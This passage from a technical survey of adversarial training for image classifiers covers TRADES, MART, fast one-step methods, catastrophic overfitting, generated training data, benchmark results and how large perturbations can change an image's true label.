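Ordinary regularization also keeps weights small, by adding a penalty such as λ‖w‖₁ to the average of the loss h(y(w·x + b)), with λ chosen by the user. Adversarial training puts the norm inside the loss, so the penalty's strength depends on how well the classifier does on each image. With logistic loss, a small increase in ‖w‖\* at a fixed clean margin raises an image's loss by ε·s times that increase, where s is the probability the classifier assigns to the wrong class under attack. The penalty's strength is therefore 0.5ε for an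 image on which the attacked classifier is undecided, and 0.01ε for one on which it is 99% sure of the correct answer.

Goodfellow and colleagues saw this as an advantage, because the penalty fades once the classifier has a large enough margin. On MNIST, they trained maxout networks successfully with ε = 0.25, while even an L1 penalty with λ = 0.0025 on the first layer was too strong.

Galloway, Tanay and Taylor (2018), in *Adversarial Training Versus Weight Decay*, objected that the penalty fades only when ε is small. For an L2 ball, the margin under attack is ‖w‖₂(y·d(x) − ε), where d(x) is the signed distance from the image to the decision boundary. Adversarial training therefore acts as if every image were closer to the boundary by ε. Weight decay, a penalty on ‖w‖₂, instead changes how steeply the loss rises with distance. If ε is larger than most of the distances, even a good classifier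 has negative margins under attack, and the penalty stays strong.

Galloway and colleagues compared FGSM training with weight decay on Goodfellow and colleagues' task of telling 3s from 7s. FGSM training with ε = 0.25 raised accuracy under attack from 1% to about 71% and lowered clean accuracy from 98.4% to around 96%. Weight decay, starting from the difference between the average 3 and the average 7, gave about the same clean accuracy and 41% under attack. Galloway and colleagues still preferred weight decay, because setting a small number of well-chosen pixels to white lowered the FGSM-trained classifier's accuracy to chance. Such changes lie far outside the L∞ ball used in training, so this result shows that the ball leaves out some effective attacks, not that training failed within it.

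Training failed when they increased the radius to 0.5. Ribeiro, Bach and colleagues (2023), in *Regularization properties of adversarially-trained linear regression*, derived the point at which this happens for a linear model with squared loss. All its weights become zero exactly when ε is at least

‖Σ yᵢxᵢ‖ / Σ |yᵢ|,

measured in the norm of the ball. If half the images have the label +1 and half have −1, this is half the distance between the average images of the two classes. A perturbation of that size can move both averages to the same midpoint, where no linear score can tell them apart. Average pixel values differ by at most 1, so under L∞ this happens at a radius of 0.5 at the latest.

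At smaller radii, the same paper found that L∞ training closely resembles Lasso, a regression method with an L1 penalty that sets many weights to zero. L2 training resembles ridge regression, which penalizes the squared L2 norm and shrinks the weights but usually sets none to zero. On data from 442 diabetes patients, the weights from L∞ training and from Lasso were almost indistinguishable.

A deep network has no such formula. If the ball is small enough that the loss is nearly linear within it, the highest loss is about L(x) + ε‖g‖\*, where g is the gradient of the loss with respect to the input. Adversarial training therefore acts roughly like a penalty on g rather than on the weights.

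### Comparison with random noise

Random changes of the same size mostly cancel, as in the earlier example of a linear score with 3,072 weights of size 0.01. For an image exactly on that classifier's decision boundary, randomly moving each value up or down by 8/255 raises the average logistic loss by about 0.00004. The worst perturbation in the same L∞ ball raises it by about 0.59, about 15,000 times as much.

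Goodfellow and colleagues found a similar contrast in practice. They trained maxout networks on MNIST images with random noise of up to 0.25 per pixel. The network trained with every pixel shifted up or down by the full 0.25 had an error rate of 86.2% under FGSM, and the one trained with shifts drawn uniformly from the whole range had an error rate of 90.4%. Both were close to the 89.4% of a network trained without noise.

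### TRADES

The standard objective does not distinguish between images that the classifier gets wrong anyway and images that only an attack makes it get wrong. Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, separated the two. An image counts towards the robust error if the classifier misclassifies it without an attack, or if the classifier gets it right but some perturbation in the ball crosses the decision boundary. Their method, TRADES, has a term for each case:

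L(f(x), y) + β · max_δ KL(p(x) ‖ p(x + δ)), with ‖δ‖p ≤ ε.

In this formula, f(x) is the network's output and p(x) is its list of class probabilities. The Kullback–Leibler divergence KL(p ‖ q) = Σ pᵢ log(pᵢ/qᵢ) measures how far the probabilities q are from p, and is zero when they are equal. The first term trains the network to give the right answer on the clean image, and the second trains it to give the same answer throughout the ball, whether or not that answer is right. At δ = 0 the divergence is at its minimum and its gradient is zero, so the attack starts from a tiny random perturbation.

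Raising β, which Zhang and colleagues write as 1/λ, trades clean accuracy for robust accuracy. For a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, with an L∞ radius of 0.031, they measured:

| β | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under 20-step PGD |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 91.3% | 26.5% |
| 1 | 87.0% | 44.7% |
| 5 | 81.7% | 50.6% |

With β = 6 and a wider network, TRADES reached 84.9% accuracy on clean images and 56.6% under PGD. Mądry and colleagues' network reached 87.3% and 47.0% in the same comparison.

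### MART, virtual adversarial training and AdvProp

When the network misclassifies a clean image, the second term of TRADES still rewards it for repeating the wrong answer on the perturbed one. MART, short for misclassification aware adversarial training, handles these images differently. Wang, Zou and colleagues introduced it in 2020 with the loss

BCE(p(x + δ), y) + λ · KL(p(x) ‖ p(x + δ)) · (1 − p_y(x)).

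PGD finds δ by maximizing ordinary cross-entropy. The BCE term is the cross-entropy on the perturbed image plus −log(1 − q), where q is the highest probability of any wrong class, so it applies the dataset's label directly to the perturbed image. The consistency term is weighted by 1 − p_y(x), so it counts most when the network gives the correct class a low probability on the clean image. The weight is 0.05 when that probability is 95% and 0.9 when it is 10%.

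Virtual adversarial training, which Miyato and colleagues developed before TRADES, uses the network's current prediction for a clean image as a "virtual" label. It looks for the small L2 perturbation that changes this prediction most, then trains the network to keep its prediction the same under that perturbation. The gradient of the change is zero at the clean image, so the method computes the gradient at a tiny random offset and uses it as the direction of the perturbation. This consistency loss doesn't require true labels, so the method can train on unlabeled images as well as labeled ones, which also contribute an ordinary loss, and is useful when labels are scarce.

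Zhang and colleagues noted that TRADES can use unlabeled images in the same way. *Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy* (2020) gives a version in which an ordinarily trained network supplies the target predictions for those images.

AdvProp, published in 2019, uses perturbed images to raise clean accuracy rather than robustness. It minimizes the sum of the losses on clean and perturbed images, much as Goodfellow and colleagues did, but uses separate batch normalization for each kind. Clean and perturbed images produce different means and spreads inside the network, so shared statistics would fit neither well. After training, the network keeps only the batch normalization for clean images. On ImageNet, AdvProp raised the clean accuracy of the large network EfficientNet-B7 by 0.7 percentage points.

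### A recipe for CIFAR-10

Two recipes, five years apart, show which settings researchers use and how little the attack itself has changed:

| Setting | Zhang and colleagues | Bartoldson and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Network | WideResNet-34-10 | WideResNets of several sizes |
| L∞ radius | 0.031 | 8/255 (about 0.0314) |
| PGD in training | 10 steps of 0.007 | 10 steps of 2/255 |
| Loss | TRADES, β = 6 | TRADES, β = 5 |
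| Images per batch | 128 | 1,024 or 2,048 |
| Learning rate | 0.1 | 0.1 to 0.3, depending on the amount of data |
| Training images | 100 passes over the training set | Up to 300 million generated images |

In both recipes, ten steps are enough to cross the whole width of the ball.

Bartoldson and colleagues also used several standard training techniques. They applied label smoothing of 0.1, which sets the target for the correct class slightly below 100%. They set momentum to 0.9 and weight decay to 0.0005, and kept a running average of the weights, retaining 99.5% of the old average at each update. Their best network reached 74% accuracy under AutoAttack.

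### What the perturbed image inherits

All of these methods assume that a perturbed image still belongs to the class of the original:

| Method | What the attack increases | Target for the perturbed image |
|---|---|---|
| Standard adversarial training | Loss for the dataset's label | The dataset's label |
| TRADES | Difference from the clean prediction | The clean prediction |
| MART | Loss for the dataset's label | The dataset's label and the clean prediction |
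| Virtual adversarial training | Difference from the clean prediction | The clean prediction |
| AdvProp | Loss for the dataset's label | The dataset's label |

Virtual adversarial training, which does not need labels, also assumes that a perturbation within the norm bound leaves the image's correct class unchanged. If such a perturbation turns a 3 into a 7, the method still trains the network to give both images the same answer.

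Zhang and colleagues' example of a conflict between accuracy and robustness depends on perturbations that change the correct label. Their "images" are points on a line from 0 to 1, and the correct label switches every ε. A classifier that labels every point correctly has a clean error of 0% and a robust error of 100%, while one that always gives the same answer has 50% for both. The perfect classifier has the higher robust error because every point lies within ε of a stretch with the other label, but its answer changes only where the correct label changes too.

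Theoretical guarantees also weaken as the perturbation approaches the size of the features that define the class. *Benign Overfitting in Adversarial Training for Vision Transformers* (Zhang, Ding and colleagues, 2026) analyzes a simplified network on artificial images. One patch of each image carries a class signal of length ‖μ‖, the other patches contain only noise, and the attack can change each patch by up to τ in L2 norm. For small enough τ, the paper's upper bound on the robust test error has the form exp(−K(1 − τ/‖μ‖)²), where K grows with the signal-to-noise ratio. As τ approaches ‖μ‖, the exponent shrinks towards zero and the bound becomes useless.

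The assumption that the original label stays correct can also become less safe as training succeeds. While a classifier recognizes horses by a source tag, the attack changes the tag, and the label "horse" remains correct. Once the classifier relies on the animal's shape, the attack changes the shape, and the label may no longer fit. Galloway and colleagues described the extreme case for their linear model, in which the decision boundary is nearly perfect and ε exceeds an image's distance from it. The perturbed image then belongs to the other class.

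## Training cost, overfitting and the need for more data

Adversarial training runs an attack on every image in every pass through the data, and the attack takes up most of the computation. An ordinary training step needs one forward pass, which computes the network's output, and one backward pass, which computes the gradient. Each PGD step adds another pair, so ten-step training needs eleven pairs of passes per image, and FGSM training needs two. The actual increase in computation is somewhat smaller, because an attack step can skip the gradient with respect to the weights. *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2024) cites an estimate that training a robust network takes 3 to 30 times as long as training an ordinary one.

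### Free and fast adversarial training

A single backward pass can compute the gradients for both the weights and the image, but PGD training uses only the image gradient until its last pass. Free adversarial training, which Shafahi, Najibi and colleagues introduced in 2019, uses both gradients on every pass. It repeats each batch several times in a row and updates the weights and the perturbation together each time. To limit the total computation, it makes fewer passes through the data. With eight repetitions, 25 passes through the data take about as much computation as 200 passes of ordinary training. The drawback is that each perturbation is slightly out of date, because the weights have changed since the attack computed it.

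Wong, Rice and Kolter (2020) returned to a single FGSM step but started it from a random point in the ball. Their method moves 1.25ε along the sign of the gradient at that point and clips the result to the ball. *FastAT Benchmark* (Pan and Yao, 2026) compared more than twenty methods on CIFAR-10, training a ResNet-18 for 100 passes with the same settings each time. PGD training took about 7,000 seconds, while free training and FGSM with a random start each took under 2,000.

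Another way to save time is to use a weak attack for most of the training and a stronger one at the end. Wang, Li and colleagues first trained a vision transformer on ImageNet pictures shrunk to 112 × 112 pixels, then briefly on full-size pictures with three PGD steps. Using one PGD step instead of three in the first stage halved the computation for that stage, and the final network had 52.5% accuracy under 20-step PGD either way.

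### How catastrophic overfitting happens

Training on one-step attacks such as FGSM can fail abruptly. Within a few passes through the data, accuracy under PGD drops to nearly zero while accuracy under FGSM rises. Researchers call this catastrophic overfitting because the network has overfitted to one attack and lost its robustness to others.

Pan (2026), in *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See*, trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with plain FGSM at a radius of 8/255. To record the failure, he saved the weights every few dozen batches (one pass through the data takes about 380).

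1. For roughly the first 20 passes, training works. The FGSM perturbation points in much the same direction as the PGD perturbation, and accuracy under ten-step PGD reaches about 45%.
2. Over the next 200 to 300 batches, the two directions separate. The cosine of the angle between them falls from 0.79 to 0.32, with no clear sign of trouble yet in the accuracy figures.
3. PGD accuracy then collapses within about 75 batches. Between two checkpoints 100 batches apart, it fell from 44% to 11%, while clean accuracy rose from 73% to 80%.
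4. After the collapse, FGSM barely raises the loss, so the network is in effect training on clean images. Its accuracy under three PGD steps climbs to 86%, although ten steps still defeat it.

During the collapse, the images that the network had classified with the smallest margins tended to fail first. The order was similar in a second network that Pan trained independently.

### Why one-step training fails

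FGSM finds the worst perturbation only if the loss is nearly linear across the ball. A network can lower its loss on FGSM images by becoming robust, but also by making the loss curve so that FGSM misses the worst perturbations. Suppose that moving a fraction t of the way from an image to the FGSM image raises the loss by 4t(1 − t). The loss rises at first, so FGSM takes its full step in that direction to t = 1, where the loss is no higher than at the start. Two PGD steps, each a quarter of the distance, reach t = 0.5, where the loss is higher by 1. One-step training never uses the perturbation at t = 0.5, so it doesn't train the network to resist it.

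A random start varies where the attack lands and also shortens the perturbation. With a uniform start and a step of 1.25ε, the average change to a pixel value is about 0.86ε, compared with ε for plain FGSM. Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2020) argued that the shortening matters more than the randomness, because the loss is closer to linear over shorter distances. This would explain why a random start often delays the collapse but does not reliably prevent it.

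*Unveiling the Backdoor Mechanism Hidden Behind Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training* (2026) compares the failure to a backdoor, a hidden rule that makes a network return a particular class whenever a certain pattern appears. The comparison is plausible because FGSM uses the label to compute the perturbation, so the perturbation's pattern can reveal the label and itself become an artifact. This would also explain why the FGSM-trained network of Mądry and colleagues was more accurate on FGSM images than on clean ones.

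Neither account explains why further training does not repair the damage. Pan tested this by moving the weights in a straight line from their running average, which was still robust, to their collapsed values. Along this path, the FGSM training loss changed by no more than 7.5%, while the network lost about three quarters of its PGD accuracy. Since the training loss is almost the same at both ends, its gradient does little to move the weights back toward the robust average.

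### Remedies for catastrophic overfitting

*SORA* sorts most remedies into added randomness, penalties in the loss and step sizes that adapt during training. Some representative methods are:

- N-FGSM starts from noise that can extend beyond the ball, and does not clip the result.
- GradAlign penalizes differences in direction between the input gradients at an image and at a nearby point, which keeps the loss closer to linear.
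- FGSM-PGI starts from perturbations found earlier in training. Storing them takes memory: on Tiny-ImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet, it needed 18.6 GB, about four times as much as plain FGSM.
- LIET, from 2025, removes information about the label from the perturbation.

Pan and Yao's results on CIFAR-10, averaged over three runs, were:

| Training method | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under AutoAttack | Time in seconds |
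|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 69.2% | 37.3% | 1,996 |
| FGSM with a random start | 77.7% | 43.1% | 1,902 |
| Free | 75.2% | 44.3% | 1,979 |
| N-FGSM | 78.6% | 47.8% | 1,941 |
| GradAlign | 79.4% | 48.0% | 5,612 |
| FGSM-PGI | 79.7% | 49.9% | 2,647 |
| LIET | 80.7% | 50.0% | 2,605 |
| PGD with weight averaging | 82.4% | 50.5% | 7,027 |

For every run, Pan and Yao kept the version of the network with the highest PGD accuracy on held-out images. The 37.3% for plain FGSM therefore comes from a network saved before any collapse. The best one-step methods come within about half a point of PGD training in less than 40% of its time, although their clean accuracy is slightly lower. GradAlign saves little time because its penalty requires extra gradient computations.

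Average accuracy can hide the failure of individual training runs. ELLE, another method that encourages a linear loss, averaged 47% accuracy under 50-step PGD but 32% under AutoAttack, with a standard deviation of 25 points between runs. At least one run must have failed in a way that PGD largely missed.

Pan's own remedy uses the running average of the weights, which drifts much more slowly than the weights themselves. After each pass, the program measures PGD accuracy on held-out images. If accuracy is more than 8 points below its best so far, it replaces the current weights with the average. Pan added this rule to a one-step method that had collapsed in two of four runs. With the rule, none of four runs collapsed, and accuracy under AutoAttack averaged 50.45%, with about half the computation of PGD training.

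The threshold must be chosen carefully. One run ended at 50.6% with a threshold of 8 points but at 7.9% with a threshold of 10, because the later reset used an average that already included some of the drift. The rule also can't make plain FGSM training work, because the average eventually drifts there too. Four successful runs are weak evidence that the method is reliable, and Pan calculates that they are consistent with a true failure rate as high as 53%.

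### Robust overfitting

PGD training avoids the sudden collapse, but it still overfits gradually. Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020) found that robust accuracy on test images usually peaks soon after the first cut in the learning rate, then declines for the rest of training, even though the loss on perturbed training images keeps falling. They called this robust overfitting.

*Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training* (2025) links both kinds of overfitting to the loss of features that several classes share, such as wheels for cars and trucks. In its measurements, the network gradually relies less on shared features during robust overfitting and almost completely stops using them during catastrophic overfitting. These measurements do not establish that losing the shared features causes the loss of robustness.

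The simplest remedy for overfitting is early stopping, which keeps the weights from when robust accuracy on held-out images was highest. Rice and colleagues found that early stopping alone improved PGD training as much as nearly all the changes others had proposed since 2017. Some of the gains from those changes may therefore have come from stopping training at a better time.

Weight averaging helps further. After every update, the program computes

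w̄ ← 0.9995·w̄ + 0.0005·w,

where w is the current set of weights and w̄ the average. This gives most influence to the last 2,000 or so updates, about five passes through CIFAR-10 with batches of 128, and smooths out much of the movement between them. In Pan and Yao's tests, averaging raised the AutoAttack accuracy of PGD training from 44.3% to 50.5% on CIFAR-10 and from 21.4% to 26.9% on CIFAR-100. The gain on CIFAR-10 came at a cost of 3 points of clean accuracy. Both versions already used early stopping, so averaging adds something that early stopping does not provide.

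Fitting the training images perfectly is not always harmful. Zhang, Ding and colleagues proved that a simplified transformer can reach almost zero loss on perturbed training images and still be robust on new ones. One condition is that the number of training images, multiplied by the square of the signal-to-noise ratio, is large enough. If the class signal is half as strong relative to the noise, the network needs four times as many images to meet this condition.

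### Why robust learning needs more images

A linear example shows how an attack increases the amount of data a classifier needs. Suppose an image has 3,072 values, each the sum of a signal and random noise with a standard deviation of 4. The signal is 1 or −1 at each position and has the opposite sign in the other class. The classifier multiplies every image from the second class by −1, averages the n training images and uses the result as its weights. Each weight is then the correct signal plus an error with a standard deviation of 4/√n.

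On a clean image, the errors in the 3,072 weights mostly cancel. An L∞ attack lowers the margin by ε times the sum of the weights' sizes, and in that sum the errors add up. With ε = 0.5, which is half the signal in each value, the expected error rates are:

| Training images | Error on clean images | Error under attack |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | under 0.1% | about 98% |
| 4 | under 0.1% | about 26% |
| 16 | under 0.1% | under 0.1% |

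In a simple statistical model of image data, a classifier trained on one image can be almost perfect without an attack but almost always wrong under attack. Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) proved that, in a model of this kind, the number of training images needed for high accuracy under attack grows roughly with the square root of the number of values in each image, whatever the training method.

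### Unlabeled and generated images

CIFAR-10 has only 50,000 training images, so researchers looked for more. Carmon, Raghunathan and colleagues (2019) took 500,000 unlabeled photographs from the larger collection that CIFAR-10 was drawn from. They labeled these with an ordinarily trained classifier, then adversarially trained a network on the old and new images together. The network had 59.5% accuracy under AutoAttack and 89.7% on clean images. The additional images improved the results even though some of their labels must have been wrong.

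Diffusion models removed the need to collect more photographs. Such a model learns to remove noise from images and can then generate new ones from pure noise. Gowal, Rebuffi and colleagues (2021) trained a WideResNet-70-16 with 100 million generated images and reached 66.1% robust accuracy. Wang, Pang and colleagues (2023) trained the same architecture for the same number of passes with 50 million images from a better diffusion model. Robust accuracy rose to 70.69%, and clean accuracy rose from 88.7% to 93.3%. Since they used half as many images, image quality probably explains most of the gain.

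A more direct test of generated images comes from Wu, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness*. They trained the same transformer on CIFAR-10 several times and varied only the share of generated images in the training data, drawing on the 50 million images from 2023:

| Share of generated images | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under 40-step PGD |
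|---|---|---|
| 0% | 77.2% | 56.9% |
| 50% | 93.3% | 71.3% |
| 90% | 94.4% | 73.8% |
| 100% | 94.4% | 73.6% |

The transformer did far better when trained only on generated images than when trained only on the real training set. Wu and colleagues also used the final weights in their main experiments, without early stopping, which suggests that robust overfitting is a much smaller problem when images rarely repeat.

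Pan and Yao exclude generated images from their benchmark. They warn that hundreds of millions of these images can make the training and test data less distinct and overstate robustness. A generator trained only on the training set cannot copy the test images, but it can produce many images very similar to them. The gains may therefore be larger on CIFAR-10 than on photographs from another source.

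### The best robust accuracies

In July 2026, the newest network on RobustBench, the public leaderboard, still dated from 2024, according to Bunzel (2026), in *VanillaBench*. The leaderboard does not include every strong result, however. The highest published accuracies under AutoAttack include:

| Test | Network | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, L∞, 8/255 | MeanSparse, WideResNet-94-16 | 93.6% | 75.28% |
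| CIFAR-10, L∞, 8/255 | Wu and colleagues, ViT-L/2 | 95.8% | 74.97% |
| CIFAR-10, L2, 0.5 | MeanSparse, WideResNet-70-16 | 95.5% | 87.3% |
| CIFAR-10, L2, 0.5 | Wu and colleagues, ViT-L/2 | 97.0% | 86.1% |
| ImageNet, L∞, 4/255 | AdvXL, ViT-g/14 | 83.9% | 71.0% |
| ImageNet, L∞, 4/255 | MeanSparse, Swin-L | 78.8% | 62.1% |

MeanSparse, a method by Amini, Teymoorianfard and colleagues (2024), modifies a network after adversarial training. It removes small variations by replacing internal values close to their average with the average itself. On CIFAR-10, it improved on the 73.71% robust accuracy that Bartoldson and colleagues had reached with the same architecture by about 1.6 points. But the gradient is zero wherever the operation flattens the values, and Amini and colleagues acknowledge that this masks gradients, so part of the gain could reflect a weaker attack. Wu and colleagues reached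 74.97% through training alone, with higher clean accuracy, and theirs is arguably the more reliable record. That run took five times as many passes as their standard run, which reached 72.2%.

On ImageNet, Wang, Li and colleagues' AdvXL method scored almost 9 points above the leaderboard's best. Their largest network has about a billion weights and was trained on a collection of more than a billion web images before the final stage on ImageNet. Web images come with captions instead of class labels, so a fixed text network turned each caption into a list of numbers, and the image network learned to produce a matching list for the perturbed image. This training assumes that the caption still describes the image after the attack, much as ordinary adversarial training assumes that the label still applies.

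More data helped AdvXL even without longer training. Training a mid-sized network on the same number of images, drawn from a collection ten times as large, raised its accuracy under PGD by 1.4 points. The benefits also extended to norms not used in training. The largest network was trained only on L∞ perturbations but reached 70.4% accuracy at an L2 radius of 2 and 46.7% at an L1 radius of 75, about 13 to 14 points above the previous best for L∞-trained networks.

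Robust networks still make more mistakes on clean images. Bunzel compared 186 of them with ordinary classifiers of the same or a similar architecture. On CIFAR-10 under L∞, the robust networks were on average 7.6 points less accurate. The gap was 17.5 points on CIFAR-100 and 8.5 on ImageNet. The CIFAR figures are approximate because Bunzel often had to substitute a related architecture. Even the network of Wu and colleagues is about 4 points less accurate than the best ordinary classifier on CIFAR-10, which reaches 99.5%, and AdvXL is about 7 points below the best on ImageNet, which reaches 91.0%.

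The best CIFAR-10 networks still misclassify a quarter of the test images under attack. Bartoldson and colleagues predict from their scaling laws that larger networks and more data would raise robust accuracy only to about 90%.

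## How large a perturbation can be before the true label changes

Some of the errors that the best CIFAR-10 networks still make under attack may come from the test rather than the network, because a perturbed image may no longer match its label. Adversarial training carries the same risk, since it teaches the classifier to give every perturbed image its original label. How often that label is wrong depends on how the perturbation radius compares with the smallest change that alters an image's true class.

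### The label-change distance

Tramèr and colleagues defined this smallest change with their labeling oracle, which answers "garbage" for an image that shows none of the classes. For an image x with true label y, the label-change distance is

ε*(x) = the smallest ‖δ‖ for which the true label of x + δ is a class other than y.

Unrecognizable images do not count as a class in the definition of ε*. For example, an L∞ perturbation of 0.5 can turn any MNIST digit into a uniform gray square, which is not a different digit. An image can therefore become unrecognizable, making its original label wrong, at a radius smaller than ε*.

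The label-change distance depends on the norm and the image. In one of Tramèr and colleagues' examples, changing 20 pixels turns a 3 into a 5, so the L0 distance for that 3 is at most 20. Finding the exact distance would require showing people every smaller change, so experiments can give only upper bounds.

Ordinary adversarial examples, which Tramèr and colleagues call sensitivity-based, change a classifier's answer without changing the image's true label. A perturbation can also change the true label while the classifier keeps its old answer, which makes the image an invariance-based adversarial example. Jacobsen and colleagues introduced invariance-based examples in 2019 without limiting the size of the perturbation. Tramèr and colleagues added a norm bound because the attack is trivial without one. If a classifier mistakes some ordinary 3 for an 8, an attacker can replace any 8 with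 that 3.

### Radii that are too small or too large

A norm would match human judgment if every image were closer to all images with the same true label than to any image with a different one. Tramèr and colleagues give a counterexample from ImageNet. They replaced the goldfinch in a photograph with a pineapple, a perturbation with an L2 norm of 19. Random noise with the same norm was imperceptible.

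Suppose someone trains a classifier on this photograph with an L2 radius of 15. Both changed images lie outside the ball, so the training doesn't prevent the classifier from misclassifying the noisy goldfinch. With a radius of 20, the ball contains both images. A classifier that gives the same answer everywhere in this ball will label the noisy goldfinch correctly, but it will also label the pineapple as a goldfinch.

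The same argument works for any image that has a harmless change larger than its label-change distance, ε*. A radius below ε* doesn't cover that change, so the classifier may misclassify the changed image. If the radius is above ε*, it includes an image of another class, which a classifier robust at that radius will misclassify. Tramèr and colleagues expect this to happen in any dataset with small objects, because covering a small object takes only a small L2 change. In practice, researchers also use one radius for a whole dataset. To be safe for every image, that radius must be below the smallest ε* in the dataset, which leaves most images with less protection than they could have.

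A distance that matched human judgment would remove the dilemma, but Tramèr and colleagues prove that constructing one is as hard as constructing a perfect classifier. With such a distance, giving each image the label of its nearest labeled neighbor would always be correct. Conversely, given a perfect classifier, one can define the distance between two images as 0 if the classifier puts them in the same class and 1 otherwise.

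### Turning one digit into another

Tramèr and colleagues tested the argument on MNIST, the only dataset for which researchers had classifiers that were robust at sizable radii. Their L0 method works as follows:

1. Take a test image, say an 8, and all training images with other labels.
2. Rotate the training images by up to 20 degrees, shift them by up to 6 pixels, shear them by up to 20% and resize them by up to 50%. None of this should change which digit they show.
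3. Find the transformed image that differs from the 8 in the fewest pixels, for example a 3.
4. Mark the pixels that differ by more than half the range and group them into clusters.
5. Apply every combination of clusters to the 8, and use a generative network to pick the result that looks most like a real digit of the new class.

The last two steps halve the number of changed pixels on average, because changing a single cluster of pixels is often enough to turn one digit into the other. The simpler L∞ method chooses a promising target digit, such as a 7 or a 4 when the original is a 1, and moves every pixel towards the target image as far as the radius allows.

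The team ran each method on 100 random test images. One author also altered 50 test images by hand in an image editor that enforced the limit. Forty people then labeled a mix of altered and unaltered digits. An alteration counted as successful if at least 70% of those who saw it agreed on a label that differed from the original.

| Alteration | Share of images with a new label |
|---|---|
| None | 0% |
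| L0, automated | 55% |
| L∞ 0.3, automated | 21% |
| L∞ 0.3, by hand | 26% |
| L∞ 0.4, automated | 37% |
| L∞ 0.4, by hand | 88% |

The successful L0 alterations changed 25.9 of the 784 pixels on average. The automated method reached only 37% at an L∞ radius where 88% was possible, so its other figures are probably too low as well. At 0.3, the usual radius for MNIST, at least a quarter of the digits can be changed into a different digit without leaving the ball.

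### Networks that keep the old answer

Another team had certified one of the tested networks at a radius of 0.4. For 87% of the test images, a proof guarantees that the network keeps its original, correct answer under any perturbation within this radius, even one that changes the label people would give. On the 100 automatically altered images at 0.4, the network's answers matched the original labels 96% of the time. They matched the labels that people gave only 60% of the time according to the paper's introduction, or 63% according to its results section. On the images altered by hand, they matched people's labels 12% of the time.

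Other robust classifiers did no better. The next table compares two of them with an ordinary network on the automatically generated images that had changed people's answer. The Binary-ABS classifier first turns every pixel black or white.

| Classifier | Robust accuracy at 0.3 | Agreement with people at 0.3 | Robust accuracy at 0.4 | Agreement with people at 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 0% | 33% | 0% | 51% |
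| Network trained with PGD at 0.3 | 92% | 0% | 7% | 16% |
| Binary-ABS | 77% | 0% | 60% | 8% |

The image sets are small, so the exact percentages matter less than the ranking. The ordinary network, which has no robustness by the usual measure, agreed with people most often.

Thresholding may explain why a robust classifier still outputs the original digit when a person reads a new one. Within a radius of 0.4, a black pixel can rise to 0.4 and a white one can fall to 0.6, so rounding each value to 0 or 1 restores the original digit exactly. Mądry and colleagues had found thresholds of this kind in the first layer of their MNIST network. A person sees the gray strokes and reads the new digit, so the original label is no longer correct.

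Tramèr and colleagues also trained a series of networks at radii from 0 to 0.4. The larger the radius, the less often the network's labels matched people's on the altered images. The effect extended beyond the training radius, so choosing a cautious radius only reduces the problem. A network trained at 0.2 had only 6% robust accuracy at 0.3, but it already did worse than an ordinary network on the images altered by 0.3 or more.

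*A New Kind of Adversarial Example (2026)* covers a related case, in which large, visible perturbations make an image unrecognizable but don't change the classifier's correct prediction. It tests this on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. On CIFAR-10, the attacked classifier stayed at 100% accuracy, while a separate recognition model, used as a stand-in for human viewers, fell to about 49%. Adversarial training did not reduce the attack's success. The direct evidence about people is limited to a pilot with five participants.

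### How an oversized radius favors artifacts

A network can learn to be robust beyond the label-change distance and still do well on test images. Tramèr and colleagues give two reasons why this happens on MNIST. The digits are centered, straightened and nearly black and white, so few images lie between two classes, and wrong answers on such images barely affect test accuracy. The dataset also contains what they call overly robust features. For instance, the number of pixels brighter than one half presumably has little to do with being an 8, but in MNIST it predicts the 8s fairly well, even under L∞ noise of 0.4.

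They made the point precise with an artificial task in which two values of each image matter here. The first is +1/2 in one class and −1/2 in the other, and it alone decides the true label. The second is +1 or −1. In general it is nearly unrelated to the class, but in the cleaned-up training data it almost always has the same sign as the first. An L∞ perturbation slightly larger than 0.5 can reverse the sign of the first value, but even one of 0.99 cannot reverse the second. A classifier that uses only the second value is therefore almost perfectly accurate on the dataset, even under perturbations of up to 0.99. An attacker who reverses the first value and leaves the second alone changes the true label but not the classifier's output, so the classifier is wrong on nearly every image.

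The first value is a core feature and the second is an artifact. With a radius below 0.5, the trained classifier could rely on either. Above 0.5, the core feature stops helping and training pushes the classifier towards the artifact, which is the opposite of what we want from adversarial training.

Tramèr and colleagues tried to prevent this on MNIST by letting the training attack rotate and shift each digit before adding L∞ noise. The resulting networks agreed with people more often than those trained without rotations and shifts, but at large radii they still agreed with people less often than an ordinary network did.

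### Scaling laws for robust accuracy

The customary radius for MNIST is unusually large. On CIFAR-10, where the radius is 8/255, the evidence comes from Bartoldson and colleagues, who set out to find how far larger networks and more data could raise robust accuracy.

They trained eight WideResNets, with 6 to 316 million weights, on up to 100 million generated images, rarely using an image more than once. The images came from seven generator settings, whose quality they measured by the Fréchet inception distance (FID). FID compares the statistics of generated and real images and is 0 when those statistics are identical. The settings had FIDs from 1.65 to 35.54.

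A scaling law is a formula, fitted to many training runs, that predicts the loss from the resources used. One of theirs is

L = 6.69/N^0.24 + B/D^0.23 + E,

where N is the number of weights, D is the number of training images, B = 9.89·(1 + FID)^−0.28 and E = 0.48·(1 + FID)^0.16. L is the TRADES loss on test images under a 40-step PGD attack. They converted it to robust accuracy with a straight line, 1.2575 − 0.7496·L.

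For their largest network in these runs, with 100 million of the best images, the three terms are about 0.06, 0.11 and 0.56. They total 0.73, which corresponds to a robust accuracy of 71%. Most of the loss is the third term, E, which neither a larger network nor more images can reduce. Halving the first term takes about 18 times as many weights, and halving the second takes about 20 times as many images. With unlimited weights and images, only E remains, and accuracy levels off at about 84%. If the generated images were also perfect, with an FID of 0, E would fall to 0.48 and accuracy would level off at about 90%.

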